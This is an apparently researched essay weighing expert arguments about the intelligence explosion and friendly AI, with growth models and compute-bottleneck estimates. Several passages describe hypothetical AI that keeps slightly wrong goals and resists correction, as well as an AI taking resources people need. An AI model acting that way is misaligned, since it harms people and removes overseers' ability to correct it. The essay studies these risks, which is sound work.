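# How outside experts have judged the intelligence explosion and friendly AI

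## The two claims and who counts as an outside evaluator

The intelligence explosion and friendly AI are two ideas from the early study of risks from artificial intelligence (AI). The first is that an AI able to improve AI systems, including itself, could become far more capable in a short time. The second is that people must give such an AI goals that are good for people and remain so as the AI changes itself, and that this is possible but very difficult. The statistician I. J. Good put the first idea into its classic form in the 1960s. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, developed later versions of it and most of the second idea at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (the Institute), a non-profit renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

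For a long time, few others wrote about either idea. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, wrote that as far as he could tell, there were no major works on the global risks of AI to cite. Other researchers' judgments are useful because the early case comes from only a few authors. The two ideas should be judged separately, since a researcher can expect explosive progress but think friendly goals are unachievable, or expect slow progress but still think the goals deserve study.

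### The intelligence explosion

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Most later writers date the paper to 1965. It grew out of talks Good gave in October 1962 and January 1963, according to his own note, quoted in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the paper's idea back to a 1959 text by Good, and notes that Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers".

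Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many quotations drop this proviso, which shows that the classic statement of the intelligence explosion already included the problem of friendly AI. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century (quoted on organism.earth). That forecast was wrong, but this doesn't refute the argument, because none of its steps depends on a date.

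Much of Good's argument rests on his definition, though. A machine that is better than everyone at everything is, by definition, better than AI researchers at AI research. But the definition doesn't settle how much better each new design would be than the last, or how long each would take to build. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, conceded that many people had come to question Good's "unquestionably", and he treated the size of the effect as an unsolved problem. MIRI's 2013 announcement, *“Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics” Released*, likewise presented it as an open problem in the Institute's research programme.

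Yudkowsky calls the unknown quantity the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra problem-solving ability an AI gains by using its existing ability to improve itself. He introduced the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction depends on k, the average number of new fissions that each fission sets off, and dies out if k is below one. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the slower breakdown of fission products. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same k, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky said he was not arguing by analogy, but the example shows the difference between the return from each round of improvement and the length of a round. An AI that can rewrite its own software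 has shorter rounds than one that must wait for new chip factories.

He then sketched three outcomes. If returns are too low, the result is a "fizzle", in which each round brings less than the one before and progress peters out. If they are slightly above the break-even point, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy and people have some chance to react. If they are well above it and the rounds are short, there is an intelligence explosion. He treated these outcomes as separate from a general economic speed-up. The economist Robin Hanson had modelled an economy of emulated human brains that doubles within months, though no mind in it is smarter than a person, so an economist can forecast much faster growth without endorsing an intelligence explosion. Hanson and Yudkowsky had debated the explosive case online in late 2008, under the nickname "foom", and later collected the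 posts as a book.

The claim breaks into four parts that an expert can judge one at a time:

1. AI systems can do AI research. Yudkowsky understood this broadly: he counted an AI that rewrites its own code, writes a successor, builds a better chip factory or earns the money for more server time.
2. The improvements feed back, so that a better AI is also better at improving AI. Yudkowsky quoted a strict version from the philosopher David Chalmers, who called it the proportionality thesis: raise a system's intelligence by some amount, and the systems it can design become more intelligent by the same amount.
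3. The feedback speeds up. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, described two opposing pressures. Each improvement makes AI systems better at finding more, but the easiest improvements go first.
4. The result is fast and large. For the Institute "fast" meant faster than researchers and policy-makers could develop adequate safety measures. Growth that sped up for a while and then stopped a little above the level of human researchers would satisfy the third part and fail this one.

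The 2010 text gave two main reasons for expecting a high rate. The first was that human beings are probably the first species able to build a technological civilisation and nowhere near the cleverest possible. The second was that, since software was the bottleneck in AI, there might be a glut of hardware by the time the right software arrived, enough to run many copies at high speed. That reason depends on industry conditions that have since changed. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. In ten of the transcripts, computing power appears as a scarce resource that companies must divide between their own research and their customers. This scarcity weakens the hardware argument for a high rate but not the first two parts of the claim.

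An expert's yes or no also means little unless one knows how the question was worded. Field and colleagues gave their participants a definition in which AI builds better AI, faster each time, until the process sustains itself and no longer needs human intervention. Yudkowsky's 2013 thesis is that an AI "can potentially" grow in capability on a timescale that seems fast to people. A researcher who expects humans to stay involved for years could reject the first version and accept the second.

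### Friendly AI

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defined friendly AI by its behaviour. Any AI advanced enough to make real-world plans had to act in ways that benefit people and do not harm them, however advanced it became. Yudkowsky ruled out solutions that depend on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, since these would fail as it improved. By 2010 the Institute defined friendly AI by its motivations instead. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote of benevolent motivations that are "reliably stable under self-improvement". This claim is harder to check because observers have to infer a system's motivations from its behaviour, and in 2010 there was no such system to observe.

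The Institute thought that an AI with a nearly right goal could still produce a very bad result. It started from the premise that human values are complicated and do not reduce to a single principle such as making people happy. An AI would not acquire these values just by being intelligent, because a system can be very good at predicting the results of its actions and still pursue almost any aim. Most aims are easier to achieve with more energy, matter and computing power, including the resources that people need to live. So a powerful enough AI has no reason to protect anything its stated goal leaves out. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gave the example of an AI that developers train to make humans smile. The AI may end up with a goal that tiny smiley faces satisfy, and cover the solar system with them. Elsewhere he described a subtler case, in which a mind has nearly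 every human value except boredom and spends its resources repeating one best experience with trivial variations.

Yudkowsky argued that a clever AI could notice the mistake in its goals and still have no motive to correct it, since it would judge any change to its goals by the goals it already had. The stability that would keep a friendly AI friendly would also make slightly wrong goals permanent. Later researchers took up the same worry with actual machine-learning systems in their work on proxy goals, which are measurable stand-ins for what people really want.

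The 2004 essay proposed coherent extrapolated volition as the AI's goal. Yudkowsky described this as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we would like to be. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request without getting him the diamond. The AI would apply the same reasoning to the whole future by modeling how people's wishes would develop with more knowledge and reflection, and it would act where those developed wishes agreed.

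The essay also addresses cases where people's extrapolated wishes do not agree. Yudkowsky distinguished *spread* (the extrapolation is unpredictable), *muddle* (the wishes contradict themselves) and *distance* (the person today would struggle to understand the result), each of which reduces how far the AI may act. A veto needs less agreement than a positive plan. The strength of a preference counts as well as the number of people who hold it, so a clear, strong preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one of 60%. If the extrapolation proved too chaotic, a young AI should call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

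Tarleton (2010) explained in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that the proposal is attractive because nobody has to program in a particular moral theory. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* names two difficulties, that nobody knows how to implement it and that human values may not converge, and adds that Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he had published it. The proposal is only one candidate for the goal, so the broader claim could survive objections to it.

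That broader claim has four versions, and critics often attack one while supporters defend another. The mildest is that people can define friendly goals. Another is that they can get those goals into a machine, so that it pursues what they meant and not something like the smiley faces. In 2004 Yudkowsky called this "the hard part" and ranked choosing a goal about midway in difficulty.

Another claim is that the AI's goals will survive self-modification. Yudkowsky and colleagues illustrated it with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people. Similarly, an AI that can foresee the effects of changing itself should avoid changes that alter its goals. In 2004 Yudkowsky thought preserving goals was fairly straightforward in theory. The argument depends heavily on the AI's ability to foresee those effects, which a sceptic could naturally question.

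The most ambitious version is that people can prove the AI safe. But in its 2010 text, the Institute offered hope of strong guarantees only about what an AI is trying to do, not about how things turn out. Similarly, an engineer can inspect a chess program and see that it searches for winning positions without knowing whether it will win. The Institute wanted proof because a self-improving AI might make a million changes to its code in a row. If each change had a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the AI's goals, the chance of at least one corruption would be about 63%. A researcher who thinks such proofs are hopeless for real software may still accept the other three versions.

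The Institute agrees that friendly AI is hard. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that it should be possible "in principle and in difficult practice", and the 2006 chapter described the danger as developers wrongly believing that they have already succeeded. So an expert who calls the problem extremely hard is agreeing with the Institute. An expert who disagrees would argue that the task is impossible, that ordinary engineering will solve the problem, or that no AI will be powerful enough to need a solution. The argument that superintelligence is far away is not much of an objection, because Yudkowsky (2015) said expressly in *The Value Loading Problem* that his concern did not imply a belief that it would come soon.

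### The Institute and its outsiders

Yudkowsky co-founded the Institute in 2000. By 2010 it was running an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and a visiting fellows programme, but it said it was too small to do all the research it thought necessary. It hoped to get others to start work on AI designs that keep stable goals, models of AI risk and growth, and emulating human brains as an alternative route to safe AI. At the beginning of 2013, around the time it changed its name, it turned from strategy research towards technical work. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy (2013) has posted a record of a conversation that October in which one of the Institute's participants explained the change by saying that the Institute needed to start making technical progress "since no one else will".

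An outside expert, for judging these claims, is someone with relevant research expertise who neither works for the claim's proponents nor takes their money. Judging whether AI can do AI research requires expertise in machine learning, judging whether the feedback speeds up requires economics, and judging whether anyone can define friendly goals requires philosophy. Few people have expertise in all three. Praise from a distinguished outsider doesn't replace an evaluation. *Creating Friendly AI* opens with endorsements from the AI developer Ben Goertzel and the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler, but neither man says which arguments he had checked. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig wrote in their leading textbook, in a passage quoted by Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence*, that Yudkowsky "asserts" that designers should build friendliness in from the start. The passage shows that the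 idea had reached the mainstream, but not whether Russell and Norvig believed it.

Independence is harder still, as the interviews by Field and colleagues show. Seven of their 25 participants worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were in academia and five worked elsewhere. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. By the definition above, the company researchers are outsiders, since the Institute does not pay them. But OpenAI's chief scientist has described a plan to build automated researchers, so an OpenAI employee who says AI will soon do AI research is also endorsing the employer's plan. The same employee may also have used systems that no academic has seen. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems to themselves. If they are right, the gap between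 what company researchers and academics know will grow.

The gap between the groups could mean that insiders know more, or that incentives at work shape their beliefs. There is no way to tell which from interviews. It seems best to count company researchers as outside experts on the Institute's claims, to name their affiliation each time, and to give their answers somewhat less weight when the question concerns their employer's products or plans.

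The kinds of evidence differ in what they can establish. A published argument can expose a false premise or a step that does not follow, but it cannot supply the value of a quantity such as the return on reinvestment. Donors have commissioned reviews of the Institute's work, and these reviewers can judge whether the research is good and relevant, but a claim may be true even if the research on it is weak. A panel's joint report shows what its members were willing to sign together. Interviews reveal the reasons behind a few people's views. A survey can show what a larger group believes if those who answered resemble those who did not, but even a widely held belief about an unprecedented event may be wrong.

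When a claim predicts something about existing AI systems, measuring those systems comes closest to testing it. The first part of the intelligence explosion claim makes such a prediction, and researchers can check it by giving an AI a piece of AI research and seeing how far it gets. They may not be able to measure the speed and size of the final result directly until the process is under way. With friendly AI, researchers can measure how a system behaves under the conditions they think to try, but this falls well short of showing what it would do once it was powerful enough to rewrite itself.

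## Arguments about whether self-improvement would accelerate

Hardly anyone disputes that better AI helps people build better AI. Critics and supporters disagree about whether each improvement would make the next one come sooner, and for how long this would continue. Some of their disagreements are about logic, and careful argument has settled a few of those. Others depend on a number that nobody has measured well.

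### One project or the whole economy

Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2008 debate was largely about whether the growth would happen within one project or across the economy. Hanson thought AI could speed up economic growth a great deal, but he expected many firms to share the gains. He held that a capable system's ability comes mostly from a large stock of knowledge and special-purpose tools that many people build up and trade, and much less from a few deep insights about design. A project working alone would therefore be competing with everyone else's combined progress. The earlier jumps in growth, with farming and with industry, had spread through whole societies. He also distrusted Yudkowsky's new abstractions and preferred ideas about growth that economists had tested on many past cases.

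Yudkowsky replied that farming and industry had not changed the human brain, whereas a self-improving AI would change the system making the improvements. His main precedent was human evolution, in which a fairly small change in brains over a few million years gave people far more power over the world than other apes have. He also argued that a process that feeds its gains back into itself should either stall or accelerate sharply, because steady progress would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate.

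Hanson's main point is that how far one project can pull ahead depends on how much of its progress rivals can copy or buy. This is an empirical question, and it is separate from the question of acceleration, since AI could improve at an ever faster rate in a dozen companies at once. Yudkowsky's last argument is about logic, and a simple growth model, described later, supports half of it.

### From intelligence to design ability

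In 2010 Chalmers argued to academic philosophers that people will build AI at the human level and then AI somewhat above it. An AI that is better than its makers at designing AI will, he said, design a better one, and this will repeat until machines are as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument depends on his proportionality thesis, which holds that design ability keeps pace with intelligence. He defended the thesis briefly, saying that a 10% gain in one generation would, if anything, lead to a gain of more than 10% in the next. His example was Alan Turing, whose design ability he thought was only slightly greater than an average person's, yet made the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance".

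David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, raised two objections to the Turing example. First, it comes from a single moment at the start of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made, so it can't show that the thesis holds through many rounds of improvement. Second, it conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Chalmers had said that his argument would work with another capacity in place of intelligence, but substituting design ability doesn't fix the example, since it is far from obvious that Turing's machines could design anything.

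Both objections are convincing, but they challenge the evidence for Chalmers's argument, not its logical form. An explosion would follow if the thesis held for long enough and the rounds were short. The argument lacks a reason to think the thesis would hold that long.

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* devoted a special issue to the subject in 2012. Thorstad sorts the critics of that period into two groups. Some, including Jesse Prinz, Francis Heylighen and Chris Nunn, doubted that "general intelligence" is a clear concept or that it applies to machines. Others, including Hubert Dreyfus and Arkady Plotnitsky, doubted that machines would reach the human level any time soon. Neither doubt has much bearing on acceleration. If human-level AI is far off, the feedback would start late but could still be explosive. Thorstad grants both points to the supporters for the sake of argument and concentrates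 on growth.

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, attacked the link between intelligence and power in a 2017 essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argued that there is no general intelligence to increase, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that the essay had annoyed him profoundly. He called the theorem trivial and said that citing it to claim anything useful about the limits of AI was "not a promising sign".

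Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) and explained the logical error in Chollet's use of the theorem. Laplace's rule for predicting coin flips, for example, gives the next head a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. After 150 heads and 75 tails, that probability is about two-thirds. The rule learns any bias the coin may have, though it misses patterns such as strict alternation, which a person would spot. Neither the rule nor the person can beat chance on sequences with no pattern. The theorem averages over all possible worlds, most of which have no pattern. The real world does have patterns, so some methods work on far more problems than others.

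His stronger argument was that a mind is only one part of a system that includes a body, tools, other people and a culture. He wrote that a clever person raised in the jungle invents very little, and that people with exceptional IQs don't take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that all humans have nearly the same brain design, so the small differences between them can't show what a very different design could do, just as the limits of the cleverest chimpanzee don't show that humans can't walk on the Moon. He also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself and in three days surpassed everything people had worked out about the game.

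Yudkowsky's reply refutes the inference from clever people to clever machines. AlphaGo Zero is weaker evidence that self-improvement would accelerate, because Go has fixed rules, and a computer can play millions of games and know at once who won. An AI researcher often has to train a model to find out whether an idea works, which takes time and a lot of computing power. How much this difference matters is an empirical question.

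### Feedback that does not accelerate

Chollet also argued that feedback loops are everywhere but rarely lead to explosive growth. For example, better robots build better robots, and investors with more money make more money. Science is perhaps the closest observable thing to a self-improving AI, and by his account it has advanced at a steady, linear pace because bottlenecks and diminishing returns offset the gains.

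Yudkowsky objected that the growth of the world economy refutes Chollet's general claim, and that calling every feedback loop "self-improving" hides the difference between slow loops and fast ones, such as a fission bomb. He "broadly" agreed with Chollet about the recent record of science, but blamed badly run human institutions, which he did not expect to find inside a single AI. Boaz Barak (2017), in *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone seldom explains a person's influence, but thought that science had been speeding up because scientists use its results to produce more. Barak, a computer scientist, began by saying that he didn't know much about the subject.

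The three men disagree partly because none of them gave a unit for scientific progress. Without one, progress over the same century can be called either linear or accelerating. There is better evidence on how much research is needed to sustain a given kind of progress, and Thorstad based the most developed version of the sceptical case on it.

Thorstad first explained that supporters of the explosive view have to show that accelerating growth would last through many orders of magnitude, not just at the start. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. World population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model of 1960 had it reaching infinity by 2026, but demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

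He then gave five reasons for doubt:

- The claim is extraordinary, so it needs unusually strong evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after allowing for inflation.
- One bottleneck can hold up everything else. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a computation as much as they like and can't speed up the rest, the whole runs at most ten times faster.
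- Physical limits close off some routes. Chip-makers already build transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- Intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the resources that go into it. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in performance.

The second and third reasons are the important ones. Almost everyone accepts that a physical limit exists, but Yudkowsky answered that it may be too high to make anyone safe.

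The fifth reason depends too much on the choice of scale. The Elo rating, the usual measure of strength at chess and Go, is logarithmic, so every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten. A straight line in Elo is therefore an exponential curve in odds. Neither scale is the true measure of intelligence. Acceleration depends on how much more AI research a system can do after an improvement, however people describe or measure that improvement.

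Thorstad also examined Bostrom's reasons for expecting easy progress, such as training AI on larger collections of text or simplifying a computer emulation of a human brain. He thought several of these could plausibly produce quick early gains, but saw nothing in them that would sustain the gains. He concluded that supporters of the growth assumptions had not met the burden of proof. He called the assumptions "implausible" in the working paper (Thorstad 2022) and "undersupported" in the abstract of the published version. "Undersupported" fits his arguments better, because diminishing returns do not by themselves rule out acceleration.

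### The returns-to-research model

A small model shows why. Let R be the research effort that has gone into AI software so far, and let S be the efficiency of that software, meaning how much AI work a given set of chips can do. Suppose that

S = R^r

so that r, the returns to research, is the number of times S doubles when R doubles. If r is small, ideas get harder to find very quickly. Suppose also that AI systems do all the research and that the number of chips stays the same. Each doubling of S then doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run, so effort arrives twice as fast as before.

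The next doubling of S needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the last one. Since effort now arrives at twice the rate, the doubling time changes by a factor of 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, which is 2^((1−r)/r). This factor is below one if r is above one, so each doubling is quicker than the last, while an r below one makes each doubling slower. The table gives examples in which the first doubling takes 12 months.

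| r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings (a gain of about 1,000 times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 16 days | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4 months | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 4.8 years | 25 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 512 years | 1,023 years |

With r = 2, the doublings take 12 months, 8.5 months, 6 months and so on, and the whole infinite series adds up to about 41 months. The end of that series is not credible, because the twentieth doubling would take about twelve hours. If training a new system takes three months, the model becomes doubtful as early as the sixth doubling, which would have to take about two months. By then the software would already be 32 times as efficient as at the start, so a lot could happen before the model fails.

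Yudkowsky claimed in 2008 that feedback either peters out or runs away. He was right about the dividing line at r = 1, but less accurate about speed. At r = 1.2, the thousandfold gain takes more than six years, which would be very fast by the standards of most industries but would leave people time to respond.

The argument that ideas get harder to find is incomplete, because in the model self-improvement can accelerate even when they do. One of Thorstad's examples is Moore's law, by which the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in the chip industry fell by a factor of eighteen, and companies kept up the pace by putting in about eighteen times the effort. That increase in effort is a little over four doublings, while the transistor count doubled about 21 times. If effort grew steadily, r was about five, far above the level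 that the model requires. Growth in the chip industry did not explode, because more transistors did not turn into more chip researchers, but with AI they might.

Whether diminishing returns prevent acceleration is therefore an empirical question, which depends on whether r for AI software is above or below one. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, looked at evidence on how fast research effort has improved AI algorithms and concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Their scenario has a demanding starting point, which Forethought's summary of the paper describes as AI systems that can handle the entire development cycle, from formulating research questions to training and refining the new system.

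*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) took the analysis further by modelling the initial speed-up and how far software could improve before reaching its limits. Both papers draw heavily on the same estimates, which Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024, so their evidence on r is thinner than the number of papers suggests. Other economists who read a 2024 survey that Besiroglu co-wrote called its evidence imperfect and mixed, though they thought returns high enough for an explosion were possible.

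Eth and Davidson considered two further obstacles. Training a system from scratch takes months, and testing new ideas often requires expensive experiments. They thought AI researchers could find ways around both. Better algorithms have made training runs and experiments cheaper in the past, so both might keep getting faster along with everything else.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026) takes the delay more seriously, showing that growth can approach infinity at a definite date only if the time for one trip round the feedback loop shrinks towards zero. If every generation of AI takes, say, a month to build, there is no such date, however much each generation improves on the last. This mathematical result doesn't refute the Institute's version of the explosion claim, because growth can be faster than any exponential without ever becoming infinite, and the Institute claimed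 only that AI would gain a great deal of capability before people could respond.

The same paper notes that a model like S = R^r describes a growing number of AI workers who never get smarter. Smarter workers might speed things up, but extra workers are not much use if there are things they can't do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) presents an economic model that separates these effects. In the model, research consists of many tasks that depend on one another, some of which only people can do. Better technology lets each chip do more AI research and also shrinks the share of tasks left to people. If that share shrinks slowly, a company can run a million more AI researchers and still have to wait for people to finish their tasks. The model leaves out limits on the computing power for training and experiments, which other economists consider the more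 serious obstacle.

### The compute bottleneck

The model with a single r treats research effort as a single input, but AI research needs both thinking and experiments. More AI researchers running on the same chips supply more thinking but no more compute for experiments. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, usually written σ, which measures how easily more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is above one, careful thought can replace most experiments, but if it is below one, a shortage of either labour or compute eventually limits progress, however much there is of the other.

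Take σ = 0.5 and give labour (L) and compute (K) equal weight. Research output is then

F = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L)

When K and L are both 1, F is also 1. Doubling the labour raises output to 1.33, and ten times the labour raises it to 1.82. With unlimited labour the second term vanishes and output reaches 2, so a company with infinitely many free researchers would get twice as much research done as before.

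This result is very sensitive to σ, however. With equal weights, unlimited labour can raise output to at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times its starting level, which is 16 times for σ = 0.8 and 512 times for σ = 0.9. Critics may well be right that a bottleneck must exist, but a ceiling of 512 times would still allow an enormous acceleration, unlike a ceiling of two.

Yudkowsky's answer to Chollet also implies a value for σ. Chollet had written that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagined speeding up AI researchers' brains a thousandfold without giving them faster computers for their experiments, and guessed that progress might go 50 times faster. In the formula with equal weights, that guess corresponds to a σ slightly above one. At σ = 0.5, progress would be not quite twice as fast, so someone who accepted the rest of his reasoning but thought compute limited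 progress more could reach an estimate about 25 times lower.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ. They collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond to such a change by using much more compute per researcher, the two are good substitutes. With this approach, they estimated σ at 2.58.

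Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version that took the size of training runs into account. As AI models get larger, useful experiments may have to get larger too, so researchers may need a certain number of experiments near the size of the best current models. A fixed amount of compute allows fewer and fewer of these. In this version, σ came out at −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

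The two versions lead to opposite conclusions. If σ is above one, better software alone could cause an explosion as long as r is also above one. If σ is below one, Whitfill and Wu's mathematics allows endless acceleration only if each discovery makes the next so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers would have set off an explosion anyway, which they found implausible. The second version also weakens Eth and Davidson's argument that companies could overcome the high cost of experiments. Better algorithms make a given experiment cheaper, but they make frontier systems more powerful in the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run on a given budget stays the same.

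Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was one-third of training compute at every company in every year. They warned that if the true ratio changed a lot over time, the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong. The headline figure for the first estimate is above one, but two of their checks gave figures that are not clearly so: 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently, and 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, when they used data from 2020 onwards. They nevertheless described their checks as giving similar results.

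One later complication is that better algorithms may only help at large scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that past algorithmic progress was faster for large training runs than for small ones. If better algorithms generally depend on scale, a company with a fixed stock of chips would soon run out of improvements it could use. But researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because companies were scaling up at the time, and with fixed compute they might look for different ones.

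Researchers working in parallel also get in one another's way. In July 2026, Phil Trammell published a paper with Epoch AI on how limits to parallel work could delay a singularity even after AI has taken over the research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites it.

The last complication favours acceleration. Compute isn't fixed, because better AI earns money that companies spend on chips. Even if a purely software-driven explosion failed, a slower one that included building chip factories and data centres could still go ahead.

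### Whether the feedback is strong enough now

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt so far to put numbers on the whole self-improvement loop. Whitfill, Wu and Trammell are among the nine economists who wrote it, so it is better read as a development of the earlier work than as an independent check on it. Tom Cunningham, the lead author, works at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do.

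They asked under what conditions AI progress would keep accelerating without more human researchers or chips. They showed that fully automated research need not lead to an explosion, because the feedback may still be too weak to sustain itself, so Good's critics are right on this point of logic.

In their calculation, progress accelerates by itself if three quantities multiplied together come to more than one:

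1. The return to research, which corresponds to r. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the inputs to research. They therefore put this at 1.
2. The effect of better algorithms on capability. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. A 2.7-fold improvement in efficiency is worth about 6.5 points on the index.
3. The effect of capability on research, meaning how much more research a company gets done when its AI gains one point.

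Nobody knows the third number. Given the other two, it has to be at least 1/6.5 to meet the condition, or about 15% more research for each point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the real figure from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said AI made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the evidence for any speed-up was unclear. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. The researchers thought fourfold was too high, and engineers' productivity gains overstate the gain in research, which also needs compute. They concluded that the feedback is not yet strong enough but appears to be getting stronger.

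That conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. The return to research is 1 only because two rough growth rates happen to be equal. The paper also lists an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, counting every stage of development. Using that estimate and changing nothing else raises the return to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, which is below the 9% estimate. On the other hand, OpenAI has said that the share of its research compute that goes to AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than threefold a year, the return is lower than 1 and the threshold is higher than 15%.

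The 9% is also an average over 16 points, and the paper suggests the effect has been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last nine points, each would have been worth about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues think a temporary acceleration is a serious possibility. AI helps most with work that a computer can check quickly, such as making code run faster, and some of this work has little room for improvement. Software that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can become at most twice as fast. AI could also get rapidly better at improving algorithms and mathematics while making ordinary progress at jobs where success is harder to judge. A temporary acceleration would satisfy the third part of the intelligence explosion claim, that the feedback speeds up, but might not satisfy the fourth, that the result is fast and large.

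Whitfill and Cunningham did not present these possibilities as a forecast. In a note for METR (2026), they called the calculation "very loose" and wrote that the evidence for any one of the bottlenecks was not overwhelming. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Much of the missing information is inside AI companies. A company could randomly give some teams more researchers and others more compute, and see which made faster progress. This would be expensive, but it would measure σ far better than 27 observations of past spending can. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper substitute, asking research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the staff, with twice the compute, and with both. Companies could also publish how much of their research budget goes to people, to experiments and to running AI researchers. The economists found no data on the last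 of these.

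## Arguments about whether friendly goals can be specified

A critic of friendly AI may still accept the idea of an intelligence explosion. Richard Loosemore called the Institute's stories of well-meant AI going wrong incoherent, but he had earlier co-written the chapter "Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable" with Ben Goertzel. The critics also disagree with one another. Some think nobody could ever write down friendly goals, while others think a sufficiently intelligent machine would work them out for itself.

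### Early critics and the Institute's replies

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought safe AI was possible but that the Institute had left out the hard part. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, pointed out that the Institute's design guidelines relied on terms such as "good", "mistaken" and "programmers' intentions" without giving a rigorous standard for them, so the programmers or the AI itself would have to decide what the terms meant.

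He also pointed out that the definition of friendliness in *Creating Friendly AI* is circular. To apply it, an AI would have to know most human minds well enough to separate what all people share from what varies between them, and then derive a form of altruism from the shared part. Only a superintelligence could do this, so the definition couldn't guide the AI while it was still learning. This is a good objection, and the Institute later treated the starting point as the central difficulty.

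Hibbard proposed a political remedy. He expected companies to build AI that pursued profit and governments to build AI that pursued power, because the most capable systems would run on five-billion-dollar computers rather than researchers' desktops. The Institute had written that any rules Congress passed would probably be unworkable, and that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to handle the problem. Hibbard was right about who would own the computers, and MIRI has since changed its position and campaigns for an international halt. But this part of his critique concerns who chooses the goals and leaves open whether anyone can specify them.

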